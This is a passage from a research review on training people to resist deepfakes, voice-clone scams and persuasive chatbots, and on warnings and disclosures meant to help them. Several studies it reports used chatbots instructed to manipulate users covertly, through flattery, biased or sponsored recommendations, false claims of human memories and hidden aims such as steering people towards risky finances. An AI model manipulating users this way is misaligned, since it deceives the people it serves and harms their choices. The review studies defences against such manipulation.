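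Researchers also need to check ratings against behaviour. In a 150-person trial by Poonsiriwong and colleagues, warnings during a chatbot conversation reduced compliance with manipulative recommendations from 71.7% to 53.7%, even though participants rarely flagged the manipulation. A test that only measured whether people could identify manipulation would have missed this benefit. Presumably, someone could also recognise every trick in a scam call and still pay because the voice sounds like their daughter's. For scams, the most useful outcomes to measure are whether people pay, give out a password or ring back on a known number.

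People rarely meet a scam minutes after a lesson about it, but 35 of the 42 studies that Lu and colleagues pooled measured the effect immediately. Protection can fade. Faunalytics' *Memory Boosters Help Misinformation Inoculation Last Longer* describes five experiments with 11,759 people on how long protection lasts and whether boosters restore it.

Finally, an average can hide large differences between groups. The preprint that pooled 30 experiments found that men, older people and those with more education showed better discrimination after prebunking, along with more suspicion. If that is right, other groups must have gained nothing or become worse, since there was no improvement overall. Comparing groups requires very large samples. Reliably detecting an average effect of 0.15 standard deviations requires about 700 people in each condition, and detecting a difference of that size between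 the effects on older and younger people requires about four times as many.

The participants also have to include the people who need protecting. The average age in the studies Lu and colleagues pooled ranged from 18 to 48, and Seabrooke and colleagues recruited nobody over 40. Even a clear result from these experiments would be weak evidence about a retired person with failing memory or a recent immigrant with limited English.

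## Inoculation against deepfakes and cloned voices

Games like Bad News teach people to recognise tricks in the wording of a message, such as emotional language. This protection probably doesn't carry over to deepfakes and voice clones, because a good fake may have nothing visibly or audibly wrong with it. The more closely a clone resembles a daughter's voice, for example, the fewer flaws a trained listener can notice. In *AI-generated images of familiar faces are indistinguishable from real photographs*, people couldn't pick out ChatGPT's pictures of celebrities, even though the researchers showed the images large enough to inspect and didn't allow mobile phones.

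A weakened dose is also harder to make for deepfakes than for arguments. McGuire could weaken an argument and still give students the same kind of attack to answer. The usual way to weaken a deepfake is to choose one with an obvious mistake, such as merged fingers. People who practise on these fakes learn to look for mistakes that a strong fake doesn't have.

Besides pointing out flaws in fakes, lessons can cover what AI is now able to fake, or teach people to ask where a recording came from and whether its story makes sense. Advice about sources works just as well when generators improve and the flaws disappear.

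### Two direct tests of inoculation

*Psychological inoculation against deepfakes* reports a preregistered experiment with 297 people. One group watched a video that warned them that deepfakes might manipulate them, and that showed and analysed weakened examples. A control group received a different intervention. Everyone then classified ten videos as real or deepfaked, and the inoculated group was more accurate by 0.625 standard deviations.

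The published 95% confidence interval, 0.61 to 1.32, can't be correct for that figure. With 297 people, the interval should run from about 0.39 to 0.86. The published interval would fit a difference in the number of videos people got right, which suggests that inoculation led to about one more correct answer in ten.

That is a useful gain, and it probably reflects more than added suspicion. The ten videos included real ones, so calling everything fake would not have produced a good score. Untrained viewers are often biased towards answering "real", and removing that bias can raise accuracy by itself, but usually not by much. If half the videos are fake, a viewer with a d′ of 1 and a c of 0.5 gets 67% right, and the same viewer without the bias gets 69%. A gain of ten percentage points would normally require better discrimination as well. This is the most encouraging result for inoculation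 against deepfakes, but it comes from a single experiment that tested people after one video.

*Immunizing the Public Against AI-Generated Disinformation* (Zhang, Kim and Scott, 2025) tested inoculation against political deepfakes. Participants read a text warning about deepfakes and their characteristics, played a game where they tried to identify deepfakes, or did neither. Each then saw one deepfake, either of Joe Biden supporting abortion rights or of Donald Trump opposing them. Both the text and the game made participants find the deepfakes less credible, and increased their awareness of deepfakes and their intentions to debunk them and look for more information. Zhang writes in *‘Inoculation’ helps people spot political deepfakes, study finds* that the team had expected the game to work better than the text.

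The design can't show that inoculation helped people spot deepfakes, because every participant saw one. Participants who had just read a warning might have found a genuine speech by Biden less credible too. The study also measured what people intended to do about deepfakes, which may differ from what they would do.

Doubting a video may not stop it from influencing viewers either. Zhang and colleagues found that deepfakes contradicting a participant's own attitude led to greater agreement with the false message, even though people tend to resist views they dislike. PsyPost's *Deepfake videos degrade political reputations* describes a study of altered videos of the American politician Nancy Pelosi and the Dutch politician Sybrand Buma. Viewers rated the videos as far less believable than genuine ones but thought worse of both politicians afterwards.

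### Learning to look for flaws

Most training experiments teach people to find mistakes in still images, and several of them included enough genuine photographs to separate discrimination from suspicion.

Rehman, Meier and colleagues (2025), in *Training humans for synthetic face image detection*, asked 184 people to judge 32 faces, half of them synthetic. Halfway through, 95 participants learned to inspect a face region by region and to look for flaws such as unnaturally smooth skin or mismatched earrings. The other 89 had a coffee break. Afterwards, the trained group caught 79% of the fakes, compared with 58% in the other group, but also called 37% of the real faces fake, compared with 22%. From those rates, d′ (the ability to tell real from fake) was 1.15 with training and 0.99 without, while c (response bias, with negative values indicating a tendency to answer "fake") was −0.24 and 0.29.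 Most of the extra catches therefore came from a greater readiness to call any face fake. Overall accuracy was 71% with training and 68% without, a difference that could be due to chance.

A shorter lesson improved discrimination more, but people started from a much lower level. *Training human super-recognizers' detection and discrimination of AI-generated faces* (Gray, Davis and colleagues, 2025) tested about five minutes of training, which pointed out flaws in six synthetic faces and gave feedback on ten practice trials. The faces came from StyleGAN3, the successor to the generator used in many earlier studies. Among ordinary viewers recruited online, the average d′ was −0.49 without training, meaning they called real faces fake more often than synthetic ones, and −0.07 with training. Trained viewers caught 51% of the fakes, compared with 31% for untrained viewers, and the bias towards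 answering "real" disappeared.

A d′ close to zero means that viewers were still guessing. The lesson seems to have corrected a misleading intuition without giving ordinary viewers a skill they could rely on. It was more useful to "super-recognisers", people with an exceptional ability to recognise faces, whose d′ was 0.02 without training and 0.74 with it. An organisation that checks identity photographs might gain more by selecting and training such people than by training all its staff. Trained participants took longer over each face (among ordinary viewers, about 3.0 seconds instead of 1.6), so some of the benefit may have come from looking more carefully.

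#### Five lessons compared

*Designing Effective Digital Literacy Interventions for Boosting Deepfake Discernment* (Geissler, Robertson and Feuerriegel, 2025) compared five short lessons on a wider range of pictures, including everyday scenes and fakes that had gone viral. The first was a text-only description of five common kinds of error in fake images, and the second added an example picture of each. The third turned the same material into a game in which players had 30 seconds to click on the error. The fourth gave people ten practice images with feedback but no explanation, and the fifth was a paragraph about how image generators work.

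The analysis covered 1,112 Americans, each of whom judged five real photographs and ten AI-generated images. The researchers then repeated the experiment with 561 others, following a preregistered plan. The table gives the results for the three lessons about errors, with d′ and c calculated from the average rates.

| Group | Fakes called fake | Real photographs called fake | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
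| Main study, no lesson | 61% | 16% | 1.28 | 0.35 |
| Main study, text | 69% | 17% | 1.44 | 0.23 |
| Main study, text and pictures | 74% | 20% | 1.49 | 0.09 |
| Main study, game | 66% | 19% | 1.30 | 0.24 |
| Replication, no lesson | 68% | 17% | 1.45 | 0.24 |
| Replication, text | 80% | 22% | 1.59 | −0.04 |
| Replication, text and pictures | 81% | 17% | 1.84 | 0.04 |
| Replication, game | 78% | 25% | 1.43 | −0.05 |

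The illustrated tips worked best, raising d′ by 0.21 in the main study and 0.39 in the replication. People's bias towards answering "real" also shrank both times. In the replication, the game raised the share of fakes people caught by nine percentage points, but it also raised the share of real photographs they wrongly doubted by between eight and nine points. Their d′ was no higher than that of people who had no lesson. The game would have looked successful if the study had tested only fakes. Feedback without explanation and the paragraph on image generators had no reliable effect on how many fakes people caught in either experiment.

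Geissler and colleagues conclude that their lessons didn't make people more sceptical of real images, but their data don't establish this. In the main study, people who saw the illustrated tips were four points less accurate on real photographs, and the 98% confidence interval runs from a gain of about one point to a loss of about nine. Each person saw only five real photographs, so the estimates are too imprecise to rule out a meaningful loss of trust.

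The benefits also seemed to shrink within two weeks. At that point, only the illustrated tips in the replication still had a significant advantage.

The examples in a lesson may affect how suspicious it makes people. Geissler and colleagues describe an experiment by Chen and colleagues in which repeated training made people more likely to call faces synthetic, probably because the training showed no real ones. A learner who sees only fakes learns little about how often real people have odd-looking ears. The illustrated tips had the same weakness, since every example was a fake.

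#### How quickly flaws change

In *From GAN-Based Models to GPT-5*, Guo, Jia and colleagues (2026) catalogued the flaws in 100 faces from each of five image generators. More than half of the StyleGAN2 faces with earrings had a mismatched pair. Among the GPT-5 faces, they found no mismatched earrings and no malformed teeth or glasses. More than half of the GPT-5 faces looked too perfect, a flaw they didn't see in the StyleGAN2 faces. Learning to check for mismatched earrings would therefore not have helped anyone spot the GPT-5 faces.

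The newer faces were easier to spot. Before any training, people correctly classified about three-quarters or more of single images in the GPT-5 test, compared with less than 60% in the StyleGAN2 test. Progress in image generation doesn't always make fakes more convincing, at least when someone uses a general-purpose chatbot to make a generic portrait. But developers can presumably remove an over-polished look more easily than viewers can learn new signs.

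The researchers then trained 524 people. Some received a general lesson on all five generators, and others received a specific lesson on only the generator they would be tested on. On single GPT-5 images and real photographs, accuracy rose from 82% to 94% after the specific lesson but stayed at about 75% after the general one. On images from Stable Diffusion 3.5, a generator that anyone can download, accuracy fell from 88% to 81% after the general lesson. The general lesson also lowered accuracy on real photographs for three of the five generators, while the specific lessons caused no significant drop.

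A second task shows why. Participants saw pairs of faces, one real and one fake, and picked the real one. General suspicion can't affect this score, because each pair has exactly one fake. After the general lesson, accuracy on Stable Diffusion pairs stayed at about 93%. People could still tell the fakes from the photographs when they saw them together, but had become too ready to doubt a photograph on its own.

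Specific lessons are hard to apply in practice because a person who receives a suspicious picture rarely knows which generator made it. The experiment had no untrained group, so part of the improvement may have come from practice or from easier pictures in the later test. The 342 people who returned five months later had lost little accuracy. Half of the follow-up questions came from the earlier test, but the results on new pictures were similar.

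#### Training the ear

Training has helped people less with detecting AI-generated voices. *A survey of AI-generated voices and their detection* (2026) reports that listeners in Mai and colleagues' experiment who heard examples of fakes beforehand were only slightly better at detecting them. It also reports that short lessons on audible cues reduced listeners' uncertainty but did not make them reliable at detecting fakes.

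Practice with feedback seems to help a little. In the online game that Müller and Choong ran, players learned after each clip whether they had been right. Accuracy was 67% in the first five rounds and 71% among people who had played more than 15 rounds, and it levelled off after about 20. Some of that rise may have occurred because people who are good at a game are less likely to give up.

The cues may also be poor. *Can You Tell It's AI?* found that AI voices often reproduced the surface features that listeners associated with human speech. Teaching people to listen for breathing would then make them more confident that a cloned voice with breathing sounds is human.

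### Telling people what AI can do

Neil Kirk found that Scottish listeners tend to assume a voice speaking their dialect is human, and then tried to change that assumption. *Vigilance towards AI voices can be nudged through a change in 'MINDSET'* reports two experiments, each with 150 participants. In one, a short message saying that AI can convincingly produce Scottish accents and dialects made listeners answer "human" less often. In the other, a warning about the risks of AI deception had a measurable effect only when combined with the message about dialects.

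The messages made people more cautious but no better at telling human voices from AI ones, according to Abertay University's *Research underpins need for public awareness campaign to tackle AI-driven fraud*. With 150 people divided between several messages, the study could have missed a small improvement, but there is little reason to expect one. Learning that a machine can speak Dundonian warns listeners that a caller might be fake but doesn't help them judge whether a particular caller is. Such a lesson should therefore change how readily they call a voice AI (c) without changing how well they distinguish AI voices from human ones (d′).

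Such a change is worthwhile for people who wrongly believe that a fake is impossible. Abertay University cites a Starling Bank survey in which nearly 46% of British adults didn't know that voice-cloning scams existed. Kirk's message may have worked because it was specific and contradicted something his listeners believed. The paragraph on image generators in Geissler's experiments also mentioned, but only in passing, that AI can try to imitate real people and places.

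The same lesson can mislead people about genuine recordings. Mohamed suggests that prebunking in Sudan should show people AI-generated content to give them a sense of what AI can do, but warns that this could increase scepticism. When Mubarak Ardol claimed that a leaked recording of him was fake, many people correctly rejected the claim, most commonly because they thought AI couldn't have made the recording. A lesson on AI's abilities would have taken away that reason and might have made his denial more believable.

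### Checking the context and the source

Advice about context doesn't go out of date in the same way, but it has other limits. One of Geissler's tips was to ask whether a scene was likely, using the fake picture of Pope Francis in a puffer jacket as the example. This works against absurd images, but a scammer will choose a plausible story, such as a car accident. Real emergencies are also unlikely, so an unlikely story isn't necessarily false.

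Asking who posted a video can also lead people to judge it by political loyalty. WashU's *Political deepfake videos no more deceptive than other fake news, research finds* describes an experiment that included an authentic clip of President Trump urging caution during the Covid-19 pandemic, which 81% of Republicans but only 58% of Democrats accepted as real. A general warning about deepfakes gives people who already doubt the speaker another reason to dismiss genuine footage.

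An independent check avoids both problems, but training studies have mostly excluded it. Participants in the image experiments had to decide by looking. Geissler and colleagues asked participants at the end whether they had searched for any of the images online, and treated a yes as a failed honesty check. Excluding searches makes sense in a study of perception, but outside the laboratory, looking an image up is one of the best things a person can do. Geissler and colleagues point out, however, that it takes time and that people must repeat it for every suspicious picture.

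### Older people in the training studies

*Financial Fraud and Deception in Aging* proposes games that would teach older adults to identify misinformation or phishing by exposing them to small doses of it. The training experiments described here provide very little evidence on whether this would help older adults identify deepfakes. Only two of Rehman's 184 participants gave their age as 65 or over, and Gray's online viewers were all between 18 and 60. Geissler's main study included 194 people aged 55 or over, but the average age was 42.

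Guo, Jia and colleagues found that people aged 18 to 24 were more accurate than older participants before training, but that the gains from training showed no consistent relationship with age. If that holds more widely, training would help older people as much as younger ones without closing the gap. This evidence is weak because the researchers divided 524 people among ten conditions and then by age, so a comparison of such small groups could easily miss a moderate difference.

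Older people are not always at a disadvantage when they know that a fake is present. In *Deepfake detection with and without content warnings*, most viewers missed the single deepfake even after a warning, but detection rose by 3.3 percentage points with every ten years of age. Prior knowledge of deepfakes made no difference. Being told to look for a fake may have helped older viewers most.

Other videos have fooled most viewers. KSL's *AI deepfake media can sway public opinion as effectively as real media* reports on a Utah Valley University study in which 632 Americans took an online survey about a fictional ballot initiative. According to Washington City Paper's *Study Finds AI-Generated Videos Influence Voters as Effectively as Authentic Political Content*, supporters of each party and independents identified only 15% to 19% of the deepfakes, and no age group had a meaningful advantage.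 Detection was so poor that there was little room for any group to do much worse.

### What suspicion costs

Because genuine calls greatly outnumber fake ones, a more suspicious listener mostly ends up doubting genuine callers. After a warning, the hypothetical listener who got 1,000 calls, ten of them from clones, caught eight clones instead of six but doubted about 624 genuine calls instead of 396. That is about 114 more genuine calls doubted for each additional clone caught.

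A listener's doubt is also very weak evidence that a call is fake. Of the calls that the listener doubts, 1.5% are fake before the warning and about 1.3% after it, compared with 1% of all calls. A listener who hung up on every doubtful caller and did nothing more would cut off most of the people who rang, including a hospital or a child really in trouble. Müller and Choong argue that awareness campaigns should address excessive distrust of real recordings as well as teach people to detect fakes.

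But a listener who doubts a caller can ring the person back on a known number instead of rejecting the call. If each check takes a minute, the 114 additional checks needed to catch one more clone take just under two hours, which costs about $57 at $30 an hour. Deborah Del Mastro lost $5,400 to a fake kidnapping call. If more than about one in 95 missed clones led to a loss of that size, a warning could save more money than the checks cost, even if it didn't make listeners any better at telling cloned voices from real ones.

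Whether the extra checks are worthwhile depends on how common clones are. If one call in 10,000 is fake, catching one more clone takes about 11,500 more checks, or about $5,750 worth of the listener's time. That is more than Del Mastro lost, so the checks wouldn't be worthwhile even if every missed clone succeeded.

People can largely avoid this problem by checking only when a caller asks for money, a password or secrecy. Fakes are presumably far more common among these calls, which are rare enough to check every time. The listener rings back however genuine the voice sounds, so a more convincing clone has no advantage. Political videos are harder to check because viewers can't ring the politician. They can look for other reports before believing or sharing a video, but this takes longer and may not show whether it is real.

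## Warnings and inoculation against persuasive chatbots

Knowing what a persuasive chatbot is meant to achieve might protect people from it. Learning to spot fakes won't, because people often already know that the chatbot is a machine. Marian Friestad and Peter Wright described this idea in 1994 as persuasion knowledge. When people recognise that someone intends to change their mind, they look for flaws in the arguments and give them less weight. A warning should help most when the intention isn't already obvious. Nearly everyone knows what an advertisement is for, but a chatbot that helps with recipes one day and discusses housing policy the next gives little sign that it is meant to persuade.

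A conversation with a chatbot is also harder to prepare for than a headline, because the chatbot can answer objections, drop an argument that isn't working and use what the person has just told it. Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026), in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, point out that people who learn that a headline is false can look up the correct information, but have no such obvious next step when they learn that a chatbot is manipulating them. They may still want its help. Poonsiriwong and colleagues add that manipulative replies come mixed with useful ones, so users can't tell in advance which to doubt.

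### A short warning

Orchinik and Rand tested a warning in two experiments with 3,208 Americans. In the first, 1,992 people discussed housing policy with OpenAI's GPT-4.1, which used either facts or emotional appeals. In the second, 1,216 people discussed one of fifteen political questions, such as the minimum wage or the death penalty, with xAI's Grok 4.5. The chatbot argued against each person's initial opinion, or for a randomly chosen side if that opinion was near the middle of the scale.

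Before the conversation, some participants read a paragraph explaining that chatbots can sound confident without being accurate or balanced and may present only one side, and that people can instruct them to persuade or manipulate. In the second experiment, a third group also learned which side the chatbot would argue.

Across both experiments, the warnings reduced attitude change by 48% (95% confidence interval, 37% to 60%). In the second experiment, a general warning reduced attitude change by 3.2 points on a 100-point scale, and a warning that named the chatbot's side reduced it by 3.5. This was not a detectable difference, but the uncertainty is roughly three points either way, so the study could have missed a modest benefit from naming the side. Trust in generative AI fell by 0.8 points more among people who saw a warning, a difference that could be due to chance.

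The average reduction was only 2.1 points. Halving a small shift would produce a reduction of about that size. For example, someone the chatbot would have moved from 50 to 54 would move to 52 instead. But the paper also puts the average shift without a warning at 8.4 points, and 2.1 is a quarter of that. The two averages weight the two experiments differently, so this comparison is only a rough check. Still, "about half" is less certain than the narrow confidence interval suggests.

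The design may also make the warnings look less effective than they were. People who give an extreme answer tend to give a milder one when asked again, even if nobody argues with them. Because the chatbot nearly always argued against the initial answer, this drift looks like persuasion. No warning could prevent it, so the warnings may have removed a larger share of the real persuasion than the results suggest.

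The participants came from an online panel and gave their opinions immediately after the conversation. The paper reports no results by age or digital literacy, so it can't show whether the warning helps the people who need it most. Orchinik and Rand caution that the warning may work differently on factual beliefs, since most of their political questions have reasonable arguments on both sides.

Chatbots may do less political persuasion in everyday use, which would leave less for a warning to prevent. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026) describes a field experiment with 3,160 people who used a chatbot for their own purposes. For eight weeks, some of them had a version that argued against their view of universal basic income whenever it could without arousing suspicion. Their attitudes moved by 0.034 standard deviations, compared with 0.36 after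 a single openly persuasive conversation, because the subject rarely came up. That limit doesn't apply when someone asks a chatbot for investment advice, since they raise the subject themselves.

#### Why a warning is not full inoculation

The warning told people that they might face an attempt to persuade them, which is the "threat" in McGuire's theory. It left out the refutation, since it didn't include a weakened example of a one-sided argument or show people how to answer it.

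Komissarov argues that a student who has been fooled by a chatbot's invented reference is better protected than one who has only heard that chatbots invent things. He proposes courses in which students encounter chatbots' errors and flattery in tasks with gradually higher stakes. He acknowledges that the idea is untested, and his evidence is informal observations of his own students. Orchinik and Rand found that simply telling people can have a substantial effect, but they didn't compare their paragraph with a course like his.

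### Disclosing the author or the motive

Labelling a message as AI-generated does much less. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) showed 1,601 Americans a message that GPT-4o had written in support of one of four policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. They told some participants that an expert AI model had written it, others that a human policy expert had, and the rest nothing about its author. The messages increased support by an average of 9.7 points out of 100. The AI label changed that increase by 0.1 points compared with no label, and the 95% confidence interval excludes an effect of more than about two points in either direction.

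Older participants responded somewhat less favourably to messages labelled AI-written than to messages labelled human-written. The human label may have caused this difference by making messages more persuasive to them, so the result doesn't show that an AI label protects older people.

Earlier studies had mixed results. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024) describes one in which people judged arguments less persuasive when they were labelled as AI-generated. But people can call an argument weak and still change their minds, so these judgements are a poor substitute for measuring attitudes before and after people read the argument.

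The results of the label study and the warning experiments are compatible, because the label identified the author and the warning was about the motive. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, tested both kinds of disclosure in one experiment. They had 1,500 British adults chat with the same persuasive chatbot about one of 60 policies. A third of participants saw no disclosure, and another third saw a prominent notice that they were talking to an AI. The rest saw that notice and were also told that the chatbot's goal was to change their opinion, which position it would argue for, and what instructions it had received.

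| Disclosure | Average shift towards the chatbot's side |
|---|---|
| None | 12.6 points |
| It is an AI | 13.1 points |
| It is an AI, and this is its goal | 6.3 points |

In all three groups, 98% or 99% of participants knew they had talked to an AI, so they learned almost nothing new from the first notice. But this can't fully explain why such labels fail. In Gallegos and colleagues' study, only 31% of participants who saw no label thought an AI had written the message, so the label was news to many of the people who did see it, and it still made no difference. People seem to care less about whether a machine produced an argument than about why they are receiving it.

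Participants' other answers in the British experiment fit the persuasion knowledge explanation. People who knew the chatbot's goal were more aware that it was trying to persuade them and silently argued against it more. During the chat, 15.5% of them openly disagreed with it at least once, compared with 7.1% of those who saw no disclosure. They were barely angrier than those who saw no disclosure. The researchers chose policies on which chatbots had previously been especially persuasive, so the disclosure would probably reduce persuasion by fewer points on other subjects. About 14% of the participants were 65 or over, but the paper doesn't report whether the disclosure worked as well for them.

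Since August 2026, the European Union's AI Act has required companies to ensure that people know when they are talking to an AI. On this evidence, that rule will do little to reduce persuasion. Requiring organisations to disclose the motive behind a chatbot might do more, but only when they obey the rule. Scammers won't disclose it, so potential victims would have to remember a general warning or get help from a separate program.

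#### A disclosure that failed

Telling people that a chatbot is trying to sell them something doesn't always protect them. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) asked 2,012 American readers to choose an e-book from a catalogue, after secretly designating a fifth of it as sponsored. When a chatbot had instructions to promote the sponsored books, 61.2% of people chose one, compared with 22.4% of those who used an ordinary search page. In another group, who learned in advance that the chatbot would promote certain products and saw "Sponsored" labels on them, 55.5% still chose a sponsored book.

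The difference of 5.7 percentage points could be due to chance. The two groups also took part about three weeks apart, so other differences between them could have affected the result. Even a reduction of about 12 points, the upper end of the plausible range, would be less than a third of the chatbot's influence, assuming 20% of people would pick a sponsored book at random.

The researchers suspect that shoppers noticed the labels but did not realise that the chatbot's arguments were part of the promotion. Its tactics may have made this harder to see. The tactics most strongly associated with choosing a sponsored book were adding caveats about the other books and describing them briefly and flatly. A shopper who had learned to be wary of labelled books would have had no reason to question a lukewarm description of an unlabelled one. In some conversations, the chatbot even presented sponsorship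 as a sign of quality.

The shoppers also had little reason to resist, since they expected to receive the book free and many might have enjoyed a sponsored novel as much as any other. People in the political experiments already had opinions to defend. Warnings may therefore protect settled views better than they protect choices about unfamiliar products, which would be a serious weakness against investment fraud.

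### Help before or during the conversation

People may forget a warning by the time a chatbot starts to pressure them. Poonsiriwong and colleagues compared advance preparation with alerts during the conversation, using a program called AI Watchdog. Participants planned a trip to Paris and researched a work presentation with a chatbot that gave ten manipulative replies, including flattery, biased recommendations and claims to have human memories. Two groups first read a briefing on these tactics, and one of them also wrote an example. Two other groups saw a cartoon dog bark when a separate AI system detected a tactic. One could dismiss the alert, and the other had to write a reply to it before continuing.

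| Help | Manipulative recommendations followed | Manipulative replies flagged |
|---|---|---|
| None | 71.7% | 3.7% |
| Briefing beforehand | 60.0% | 10.0% |
| Briefing and writing exercise | 59.3% | 10.7% |
| Alert that people could dismiss | 53.7% | 4.3% |
| Alert that required a written reply | 63.0% | 0.7% |

Only the dismissible alert had a statistically significant effect. In one choice, half of the people without help picked the more expensive, lower-rated hotel, compared with 13% of those who saw dismissible alerts.

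Each group had only 30 people, so the six-point difference between the dismissible alert and the simple briefing could easily be due to chance, and these results don't establish that help during a conversation works better than preparation. Combining the two briefing groups, which the researchers didn't do, gives a reduction of about 12 points compared with no help (95% interval roughly 4 to 20). That is weak but encouraging evidence for prebunking against chatbots.

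Four-fifths of participants flagged none of the manipulative replies, and the people who followed the smallest amount of bad advice flagged hardly more than those who had no help. An alert may make someone hesitate over a recommendation without leading them to flag it as manipulation.

AI Watchdog also gave people in the group with dismissible alerts about four false alarms each across the 18 harmless replies in the two tasks. The paper reports compliance only with manipulative recommendations, so it doesn't show whether the alerts also made people reject good advice.

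#### Revealing the chatbot's tactics

Smith and colleagues gave people much more detailed help. In their experiment, 488 Americans asked for advice from a chatbot with a harmful hidden aim, such as steering someone towards risky financial decisions. After the chatbot's third reply, about half of the participants began to see tags on manipulative replies. They could open a reply to see the manipulative phrase, the tactic and the motive behind it. People who saw the tags moved an average of 3.3 points out of 100 towards the chatbot's aim, 78% less than the 15.3 points for the others.

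That figure shows what the tags could achieve with nearly perfect information. They came from the chatbot's own plan, which it wrote before each reply and which users would not normally see. When the researchers tried to identify tactics from the text alone, two people agreed only moderately, and an AI classifier barely agreed with either. AI Watchdog didn't have access to such a plan, so its smaller effect is a better guide to what a browser extension might do.

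Even with the tags, people seldom confronted the chatbot. They questioned its motives in fewer than one in twenty messages and carried on without resisting in about two-fifths. Only 14 of the 488 participants were over 65, so the study provides little evidence about whether older people would find the tags useful or confusing.

### A game closer to inoculation

*Train Yourself as an LLM* by Fan, Ge and colleagues (2026) is the most direct test of game-like training against chatbots. For about 15 minutes, participants played the part of a language model in training. They predicted the next word, imitated sample answers and chose the replies that human raters would prefer. Some of the exercises involved manipulative language, and one had players produce persuasive messages about losing weight. A control group watched a video about the history of AI.

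The 274 participants then met a chatbot that asked for a donation to Save the Children, tried to get money for no particular cause, or recommended certain hotels. The training reduced the odds of persuasion by 42%, so a chatbot that would otherwise persuade half of the participants would persuade about 37% of them after the training. The 95% confidence interval for the reduction in odds runs from 4% to 65%, so the true benefit could be very small. Participants also knew that they wouldn't lose any real money.

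The training raised people's ratings of their own AI literacy, but those ratings didn't predict who resisted. Trust in AI fell by similar amounts in both groups, so it can't explain the difference either. Practising persuasion may have made people more alert to it, as inoculation theory predicts, but the experiment didn't test that explanation. It also didn't compare the game with a short warning, which would take far less time.

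### When the chatbot is right

Warnings that protect people from deceptive chatbots may also keep them from learning accurate information. In the British experiment, an AI fact-checker rated 95.7% of the chatbot's claims accurate, so disclosing its goal mostly weakened persuasion based on accurate information. The disclosure also made people more critical of the campaign behind the chatbot and more willing to support penalties against it. A health service that openly used a chatbot to encourage vaccination might provoke the same reactions.

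Some of that resistance was reasonable, because the chatbot had instructions to argue for one position and conceal its goal. Someone who knows this and discounts its arguments a little uses the evidence better than someone who takes them as neutral advice. Resistance is harmful when people reject a conclusion that the full evidence supports, as many did in the earlier experiment on economic misconceptions.

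Fan and colleagues come closest to testing whether training helps people distinguish good requests from bad ones. Trained participants were less likely to comply in all three situations, including the charity appeal. The researchers acknowledge that this resistance may be indiscriminate. Among those who agreed to pay, trained participants offered more to the charity than untrained ones ($72 vs. $63) and less to the chatbot with no cause ($43 vs. $61). This might reflect better judgement, but the groups were small and the money was imaginary.

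Orchinik and Rand found that trust in AI barely fell, but someone can go on trusting chatbots in general and still dismiss a sound argument because they have just read a warning. A better test would warn people who talk to honest chatbots as well as people who talk to deceptive ones, then compare how much each group learns or is misled.

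## Teaching people to resist scam requests

People can resist a scam call by recognising that the voice is fake, or by following a fixed rule about money however genuine the voice sounds. Common rules are to hang up and ring back on a known number, to ask for an agreed family code word, and to wait before paying. Training people to tell cloned voices from real ones has achieved little so far. Fixed rules have to be followed while people are frightened, and few studies have tested whether they manage it.

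### Rules that ignore the voice

In Barrington and colleagues' experiment, listeners recognised 61% of voice clones, so someone relying on the same skill would miss about 39 in every 100. If another person couldn't hear any difference but rang back on 80% of the calls that asked for money, they would miss only 20 in every 100, even if the clones were perfect. But ringing back only when a voice sounds odd still depends on hearing a difference.

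Each rule has a weakness. Ringing back works for anyone whose number the listener already has, including a bank, but it fails if a relative doesn't pick up. A code word works during the call, which helps when a supposed kidnapper threatens to hurt someone if the parent hangs up. But the family has to agree on it beforehand, and a relative in real trouble may forget it. Waiting needs no preparation, but it is very hard for a parent who believes a child is in danger.

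*Essential, Yet Overlooked* (2026), a study of how blind and partially sighted people prove their identity to government services, describes a family that adopted code words after a neighbour lost $15,000 to a fake emergency call. Another participant pointed out that blind people often can't use facial checks and so depend on voice, which may be the easiest thing to fake. None of the trials described below tested code words, so the case for them rests on reasoning and examples like this family's.

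### Urgency, secrecy and shame

Scammers try to stop people from checking. *Ultrasound Watermark* (2026), a paper on protecting smartphone users from voice scams, lists ten typical lines from scam calls. One is "Do not hang up or your case will be automatically escalated." In another, the caller promises to resolve the problem immediately if the listener follows instructions.

Scientific American's *Why Scammers Target Seniors* describes Anthony, an older man in California who received a call in an AI-generated voice that he took for his son's. The caller said he had hit a pregnant woman with his car. Soon after Anthony hung up, a supposed lawyer rang and demanded $9,200 for bail. Anthony paid in cash, then paid another $15,800 when a second "lawyer" told him the woman had died. After he had made both payments, his daughter suggested that it might be a scam.

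Anthony hung up on the cloned voice before he paid anything, so he could have rung his son. The clone had to convince him for only one short call, and the urgency of the lawyers' demands then got him to pay. Secrecy helps the scammer by keeping away people like Anthony's daughter, who aren't in a panic and may see the problem at once. Even when the caller doesn't ask for secrecy, victims who suspect they have made a mistake may be too ashamed to tell anyone before the next demand arrives. Ralph, a 90-year-old veteran, told an official "I just feel so stupid" after he lost $2,000 on a fake cruise offer.

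Interviews with victims suggest that many people never think to check. In *Experiencing Deceptive AI*, Zhang, Xian and Schuab interviewed seven people about their experiences of deepfake scams. Most had thought of deepfakes as entertainment. During the scam, they relied on familiar voices and on whether the social situation made sense. They were quicker to believe impersonations of people they knew moderately well and checked them less often, so they took longer to discover the deception.

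Seven people are too few to tell us how common this is, but their accounts show a limit of family code words, which hardly anyone shares with a colleague or a neighbour. Ringing back would work with colleagues and neighbours too, although it may feel rude to ask an acquaintance to prove who they are.

### Randomised trials of fraud education

*Can Educational Interventions Reduce Susceptibility to Financial Fraud?* (Burke, Kieffer and colleagues, 2021) reports the most informative trial of a short lesson. The researchers randomly assigned 1,976 American adults from a nationally representative panel to watch a three-minute video, read the same material, or do neither. The lesson explained five techniques that investment fraudsters use, such as promising huge returns or claiming that an offer is about to end. Participants then rated, from 1 to 10, how likely they would be to invest in two fraudulent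 offers and a genuine one. Three months later, half of those who had received the lesson were due to get it again in the other format.

| Average willingness to invest | Fraudulent offers | Genuine offers |
|---|---|---|
| Immediately, no lesson | 5.4 | 5.1 |
| Immediately, text | 3.0 | 4.5 |
| Immediately, video | 3.2 | 4.8 |
| Six months later, no lesson | 5.8 | 4.8 |
| Six months later, one lesson | 5.6–5.7 | 4.5–4.8 |
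| Six months later, lesson and reminder | 5.2 | 4.6 |

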